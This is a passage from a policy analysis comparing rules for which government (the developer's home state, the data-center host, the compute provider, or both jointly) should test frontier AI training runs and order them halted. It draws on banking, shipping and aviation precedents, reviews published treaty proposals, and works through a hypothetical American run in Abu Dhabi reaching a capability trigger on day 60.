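In all four fields, companies can influence which government has the main duty. BCCI had its legal home in Luxembourg, the *Amoco Cadiz* flew Liberia's flag, leasing companies registered aircraft in Bermuda, and a Canadian group explored the seabed with Nauru as its sponsor. These governments, though not always careless, were legally responsible for far more activity than they could observe or control. Duties that depend on registration tend to fall to such governments, because a company can change its registration more easily than it can move its business.

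In banking, shipping and aviation, the remedy was to let the host country act on its own territory without waiting for the home country. Seabed mining relies on an international authority instead, because the mine is not on any country's territory. In some fields governments can also transfer duties by agreement, and the results depend on which country receives them. Article 83 bis can move oversight of an aircraft to the country where its operator is based. The FSA's concession to Landsbanki left liquidity supervision to Iceland, which could not have handled a run on the accounts.

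The second government did not always act quickly. More than a year passed between the first clear warnings to the Bank of England about BCCI's fraud and the bank's closure, and almost seven months of talks with Landsbanki ended without a transfer. Other countries grounded the 737 MAX within three days of the second crash. A bank supervisor that warned the public could start a run and cause the losses it was trying to prevent, and closing BCCI required authorities in many countries to act together. An aviation authority could ground the aircraft on its own and let it fly again if the fear proved wrong. Even so, most of these governments did not act until the second crash.

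## Which country should assess the model, and which should be able to stop the run?

The developer's home state is usually best placed to assess a model in training. It can make the company hand over a checkpoint, and it is more likely than most hosts to have people who can test it. But there are good reasons to let the host state, as well as the home state, halt a run. The host controls the site, and the home government may go easy on its own company, as the FAA seemed to do with Boeing.

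Governments could divide the work by at least five rules. Under the first three, the home state, the host state or the provider state would lead, and that government would receive notice of the run, arrange the tests, make the trigger determination and order any halt. Under the fourth, home and host could each halt the run, and it could restart only if both agreed. Under the fifth, they could transfer responsibility by an agreement for each site before training begins there. None of these rules is law for training runs today, so comparing them assumes that governments would first pass the necessary legislation.

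### One government in charge

Under a home-led rule, the United States would supervise an American developer's runs in Texas, Abu Dhabi and Norway. Its testers would see successive models from the same company, which would help them recognise an odd result. The developer could send them a checkpoint, so they would not have to enter a foreign data center. A halt order would go to the managers who control the run, and it would still bind them if they moved the run to another site. No other single government has both this access to the company's models and this authority over its managers.

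Congress would have to make testing compulsory and create a power to halt training runs, since *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes federal AI governance as "executive and voluntary". It would also have to define the home state carefully. If the home state were simply the country of registration, a developer could register its training company in a country with no testers, much as BCCI registered in Luxembourg. It would be better to define the home state as the place where managers direct the research, because that is harder to move.

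Conflict of interest is the most serious problem with a home-led rule. A home government that wants its developer to win, or wants the model for its own intelligence services, can interpret an uncertain test result as showing that nothing is wrong. Foreign governments might also distrust its decision to stop a run. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which discusses American export controls on advanced AI models, reports that the French president publicly warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. If the US government halted an American run in France for safety reasons, the French government might suspect a commercial motive and would have no test results of its own to check the safety claim against.

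A host-led rule would avoid the home government's loyalty to the company. It would also cover developers whose own country has no AI law or refuses to cooperate, because every data center on land has a host country. Host officials can lawfully enter the building, and Brookings notes that some host governments may already have the power to make companies disclose data or change their operations.

The host could make up for a lack of skill by borrowing testers from another country, but it could not extend the reach of its orders. If the Emirates stopped a run, the developer could continue from a checkpoint elsewhere, and it would look for a host that was unlikely to stop it again. Governments competing for data centers would then have a reason to be lenient. Brookings warns that dependence on overseas sites could give host states leverage over American decisions during a diplomatic dispute,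 and sole authority over training runs would increase it.

The provider state could reach some developers that neither the home state nor the host state supervised well. If a French company trained on Oracle's machines in Abu Dhabi, an American order to Oracle could end the run within minutes and close the customer's accounts at Oracle's other sites. Richardson and colleagues describe the same power when they conclude that building a data center locally does not guarantee a country's digital sovereignty if a foreign company runs it.

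The compute provider cannot tell its government what the model can do, so that government is much more useful for enforcing an assessment than for making one. The rule also adds nothing when a developer owns its cluster.

### Shared control and site agreements

If either the home state or the host state can halt a run, a government that has invested in the project cannot keep a dangerous run going on its own. Similarly, other countries grounded the 737 MAX without waiting for the FAA. Halting a safe run is also an easier mistake to correct than letting a dangerous one continue, because a developer can resume a safe run from its last checkpoint but may never recover a dangerous model once it has been stolen.

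A mistaken halt that idled 100,000 chips for two weeks would still cost $84 million, at a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. The halt would be worth it if it had more than about an 8 percent chance of preventing $1 billion in damage, the Illinois law's threshold for a catastrophe. If the possible damage were greater, a smaller chance would be enough. This estimate leaves out the commercial cost of releasing the model later, which could exceed the rent.

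This rule is most open to abuse when a run is due to restart. A host that had halted a run for good reasons could refuse to let it resume after engineers had repaired the fault unless it received more chips or a share in the company. The home and host states could reduce this danger by requiring written reasons for every halt and naming a testing institute in a third country to settle disagreements. If the institute found that the model had not reached the trigger, a refusal by either government would lapse after a fixed period, long enough for that government to get a second opinion.

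A site agreement would let governments divide the tasks according to their abilities before training begins, much as Article 83 bis lets them transfer safety duties for a leased aircraft. The Emirates could leave testing of American models to American officials while keeping the right to disconnect the cluster. A host with a strong testing institute could do more of the testing itself. The agreement could also settle questions that might take weeks to negotiate in an emergency, such as where testers may examine the model and how operators would isolate the training machines from those serving the public.

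CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, an issue brief from a Georgetown University research center, suggests that the American partnerships with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia could become prototypes for later ones. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* describes a digital embassy framework from the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain, with a useful clause that would require a log of the host state's requests for access or disclosure. The log could later help show whether a host had used safety inspections to collect trade secrets.

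An agreement between the two governments may break down when they need it, as Bermuda's agreement with Russia did in 2022. In a Computer Weekly article, a commentator called the Saudi hub law "optically a fantastic move" but still asked, "Who decides the law in Saudi Arabia?" A developer could also avoid strict terms by using a site not covered by an agreement, unless its home state forbade it to train there.

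| Test | Home state leads | Host state leads | Provider state leads | Either may halt, both must agree to restart | Agreement for each site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Good, through the developer | Poor if the developer keeps the keys | Poor | Good for the home state, and for the host if results are shared | Depends on the terms |
| Technical skill | Good in the United States and Britain | Varies widely | Enough to recognise many large runs | That of the better-equipped state, if the other trusts it | Can go to whichever state has it |
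| Physical control | Only through the developer's staff | Good | Good over the provider's machines | Good | Good, if the host cooperates |
| Speed of a halt | Minutes, if the developer obeys | Hours | Minutes | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours, after long negotiations beforehand |
| Conflict of interest | Serious | Serious if the host is an investor | Serious if the provider has invested in the developer | Smaller for the halt, larger for the restart | Both governments may want the project |
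| Resistance to relocation | Good, unless the developer changes nationality | Poor | Good only while the developer keeps the same provider | Good only if the home state backs the host's halt | Poor, unless the home state bans other sites |

The most promising combination of these rules makes the home state responsible for assessing the model, lets either government order a temporary halt, and settles the details in a site agreement. The home state would also have to forbid its developers to train at sites without such an agreement. Some conflicts of interest would remain, since both governments might want the same run to succeed, but a dangerous run could continue only if both failed to act.

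### How published proposals assign the task

Published proposals seldom cover cases where the developer and the data center are in different countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries and leave the supervision of companies to national regulators. Countries would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to them. The organisation could encourage countries to enforce these trade restrictions by making them a condition of certification.

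One version of the scheme would require separate licenses for frontier models, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Before training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to tell its domestic regulator how and on what hardware it planned to train it. A licensed data center could not rent chips to an unlicensed company and would have to report customers training frontier models.

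Trager and colleagues' scheme seems to imply that, for an American run in Abu Dhabi, the United States would license the developer and the Emirates would license the data center. They also say that the "home state" would impose penalties after the international organisation had monitored a company on that state's behalf, which puts their scheme closest to a home-led rule. But their proposed import standard depends on where a developer trained the model, so the Emirates would need certification too. Without it, the developer could lose access to foreign markets even if American regulators had approved everything it did.

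The proposal does not say which regulator would license the model when the developer and the hardware are in different countries. The chapter on certification also does not say who could halt a run midway, or who would decide whether to restart it if two regulators disagreed. Trager and colleagues do consider letting a state with advanced AI monitor companies in other jurisdictions, as the FAA assesses other countries' aviation oversight. They expect this to be controversial and think it could make international certification less attractive.

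*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to prevent the development of AI far more capable than people until there is a known way to make it safe. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require advance approval for those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on a model's abilities, but argue that nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training.

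Under the draft, each member country would report planned runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction" to a central technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve the start in writing. The technical body could then request checkpoints and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities or behaviour. A country that discovered a run above the permitted size would have to halt it, and the run could resume only with the technical body's approval.

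An American developer in Abu Dhabi could be within the jurisdiction of both the United States and the Emirates. The article on training doesn't specify which country, or whether both, must report or halt the run. A separate article makes each country responsible for monitoring the chip clusters in its jurisdiction, which suggests that the host would be responsible. In their notes on banned research, Scher and colleagues discuss a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. They would hold each country responsible for its own part. The same approach could work for training, but they don't apply it there.

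Their draft also leaves the home state's conflict of interest in place. The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, so Washington could block a pause in an American run. The dispute procedure would be slow for a run on a large cluster. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The United States and China would both have to agree to a challenge inspection, and the host would then have up to 24 hours to admit the inspectors.

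Brookings addressed frontier training abroad directly in a 2026 scoping paper on which workloads belong in which countries and under what conditions, and it promised policy options in later papers. The paper identifies the host country's legal powers and leverage as risks to the United States, but does not propose who should test a model or stop a run.

### A limited job for an international body

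An international office could receive a copy of every notice without supervising the developers. Each notice would list the developer, the sites, the planned number of operations and the dates, but would not include weights or training methods. Trager and colleagues warn that an international body inspecting the most advanced companies would probably spread technical secrets. Only receiving notices would largely avoid that danger. By contrast, the draft treaty would give the technical body supervised access to all the code and data for a monitored run.

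The office would mainly help governments notice when a run had no active supervisor. If neither the home state nor the host state confirmed within a few days that it was responsible, the office could ask both for an explanation and then warn other members. It could also send testers if the home or host state lacked them and asked for help. It could not order a halt or compel the developer to provide a checkpoint unless states had already consented by treaty, but its warning might still prompt the provider state or the chip-controlling state to act.

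### A trigger on day 60

A hypothetical run with illustrative figures shows where a home-led rule and a rule that lets either country halt the run would lead to different results. An American developer trains on 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi, and each chip performs 10^15 operations a second in practice. Together they perform 10^20 operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10^24 a day.

| Time since the start | Total operations |
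|---|---|
| 28 hours | 10^25 |
| 12 days | 10^26 |
| 60 days | 5.2 × 10^26 |
| 116 days | 10^27 |

The developer would have to notify governments before starting the run, because if it had two weeks to report after passing 10^25 FLOP, the run could pass 10^26 before the notice arrived. Suppose the law requires notice 30 days in advance. Under the home-led rule, the developer notifies the United States, which tells the Emirates. Under the either-may-halt rule, the developer notifies both governments directly. In each case, the international office gets a copy.

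The notice describes the plan but can't establish what the model will be able to do. The developer therefore agrees to test a checkpoint every ten days and send the results to the responsible governments. The chips still do a lot of training between tests, about 8.6 × 10^25 operations. On day 60, a test suggests that the model has reached a capability trigger, though the test may be faulty.

American testers need the checkpoint to find out. If the model has 2 trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, they take up 4 terabytes, and a 100-gigabit connection can carry them to California in a little over five minutes. The tests take longer. If they take five days, letting the run continue adds another 4.3 × 10^25 operations, about 8 percent of the total so far, while pausing it costs $30 million in rent.

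Under the home-led rule, Washington decides whether the pause is worth that price. If it orders one, the developer's engineers can stop the run within minutes. If it allows training to continue and the second test confirms the first on day 65, Washington determines that the trigger has been met and then orders the halt. The Emirates help keep the machines from restarting but do not judge the evidence. The developer might then remove some training data, return to an earlier checkpoint or improve its safeguards. Washington tests the result and decides alone when the run may resume.

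Under the either-may-halt rule, the Emirates also receive the result on day 60 and can order a temporary halt that day without having tested the model themselves. American officials then examine the checkpoint and share the scores with Emirati officials, who don't need a copy of the weights to ask questions about the test or request another one. Training resumes if the two governments agree that the first result was wrong, and if they agree it was right, they set conditions for a restart.

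The choice of rule matters most when their final judgments differ:

| Has the model reached the trigger? | Home-led rule | Either-may-halt rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments say yes | The run stops | The run stops |
| Only the United States says yes | The run stops | The run stops |
| Only the Emirates say yes | The run continues | The run stops |
| Both governments say no | The run continues | The run continues |

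In three of the four cases, the result is the same. In the fourth, only the Emirates find that the model has reached the trigger. Letting either country halt the run then protects against an American mistake, but it also lets an Emirati mistake stop a safe run. A 30-day dispute would cost $180 million in rent. If the governments had chosen a third country's testing institute in advance, it could examine the checkpoint while the run was paused, and the Emirates' refusal would lapse if the institute found that the model had not reached the trigger.

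Requiring the Emirates to give reasons on day 60 would make it harder for them to halt the run merely as a bargaining move, because the government would have to cite a particular test result. It could still use a real but weak warning as an excuse, and officials in Washington might respond by delaying the next shipment of chips.

### Why a home state's order follows the developer

Suppose that only the Emirates order a halt, and the developer wants to continue in Norway. A full checkpoint of the model needs about 14 bytes per parameter, or 28 terabytes in total. At 100 gigabits a second, copying it takes about 37 minutes. The developer may need less time if it has already stored a recent checkpoint outside the Emirates as protection against war or equipment failure.

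The Emirates can enforce their order only on their own territory, so it binds only the site there. The company might also stop the run elsewhere to protect its other business in the Emirates.

An American order can apply to the developer's conduct and could forbid the company to continue training that model, or any copy of it, at any site. The order would also have to cover the developer's subsidiaries and prohibit the developer from giving the checkpoint to another company to finish the training. Continuing the run in either Norway or Abu Dhabi would then violate the order, and American courts could punish the developer without either host's help, as long as its managers and assets stayed within reach of those courts.

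A halt by the host alone would still delay the run, because the developer could easily copy the checkpoint but would also need a large cluster with free capacity to resume training. On day 60, the run has about 4.8 × 10^26 operations left, which would take another 56 days on the original 100,000 chips. If the developer could find only 20,000 such chips in Norway, it would need 279 days. A company with an equally large cluster available could resume almost at once.

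The Emirates' halt would be much more effective if the United States had agreed to back it. For example, American law could require the developer to stop all work on the model for 14 days after a valid Emirati halt order, while American testers examined the evidence. The United States would not have to accept the Emirates' final judgment, but the developer could not escape the temporary halt by leaving Abu Dhabi.

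Norway could also help by requiring any developer that wanted to train there to declare whether it was starting from an existing checkpoint and how many operations had gone into it. Without this rule, the count of operations would restart at zero, and the hypothetical run would look less than half its real size. Norwegian officials could compare the declaration with the notices held by the international office and refuse to let a halted run continue. A dishonest developer might conceal the checkpoint's origin, so the rule would work best if the home state also punished false declarations.

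### One run, two hosts

A developer could also split the run between both countries from the start. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites a study that found it technically feasible to link 23 large data centers with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. So the run in the hypothetical case could use 50,000 chips in Abu Dhabi and 50,000 in Norway, if the connection were fast enough.

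Each site would perform only half the operations. The whole run would pass 10^26 FLOP after about 12 days, but neither site would pass it alone until day 23. If each host counted only the work on its own territory, both could learn too late that they were hosting a very large run. The developer should therefore file one notice listing every site and the planned total, and each host should apply its compute threshold to that total.

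If Abu Dhabi disconnected its half on day 60, the Norwegian half might stall for a while because the software would wait for the missing machines. Once engineers adjusted it, 50,000 chips could finish the remaining work in about 112 days, twice as long as both halves would have taken together. The Emirates would have slowed the run without ending it, whereas an American order to the developer would stop both halves.

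A host-led rule would need a way to choose between the Emirates and Norway, perhaps by making the country with more chips the lead host. A developer could then influence the choice by moving a few thousand chips from one site to the other. The home-led rule avoids this problem because there is still only one home state.

The either-may-halt rule would let three governments stop the run. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly stopping a safe run, there would be about a 14 percent chance that at least one did, compared with about 10 percent with two governments. Restarting would also be harder, because one host could keep chips idle in the other's territory.

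The governments could limit this problem by dividing the halt into two periods. During the first 14 days, a halt by any of the three would apply to the whole run, which would give testers time to examine the checkpoint. After that, each host could keep its own site closed, but training at the other site could resume if that site's host and the home state agreed. Norway and the United States could then continue the run against the Emirates' objection. If the Emirates were right about the danger, their halt would have delayed the run by two weeks and slowed it afterward, but would not have prevented the model from being trained.
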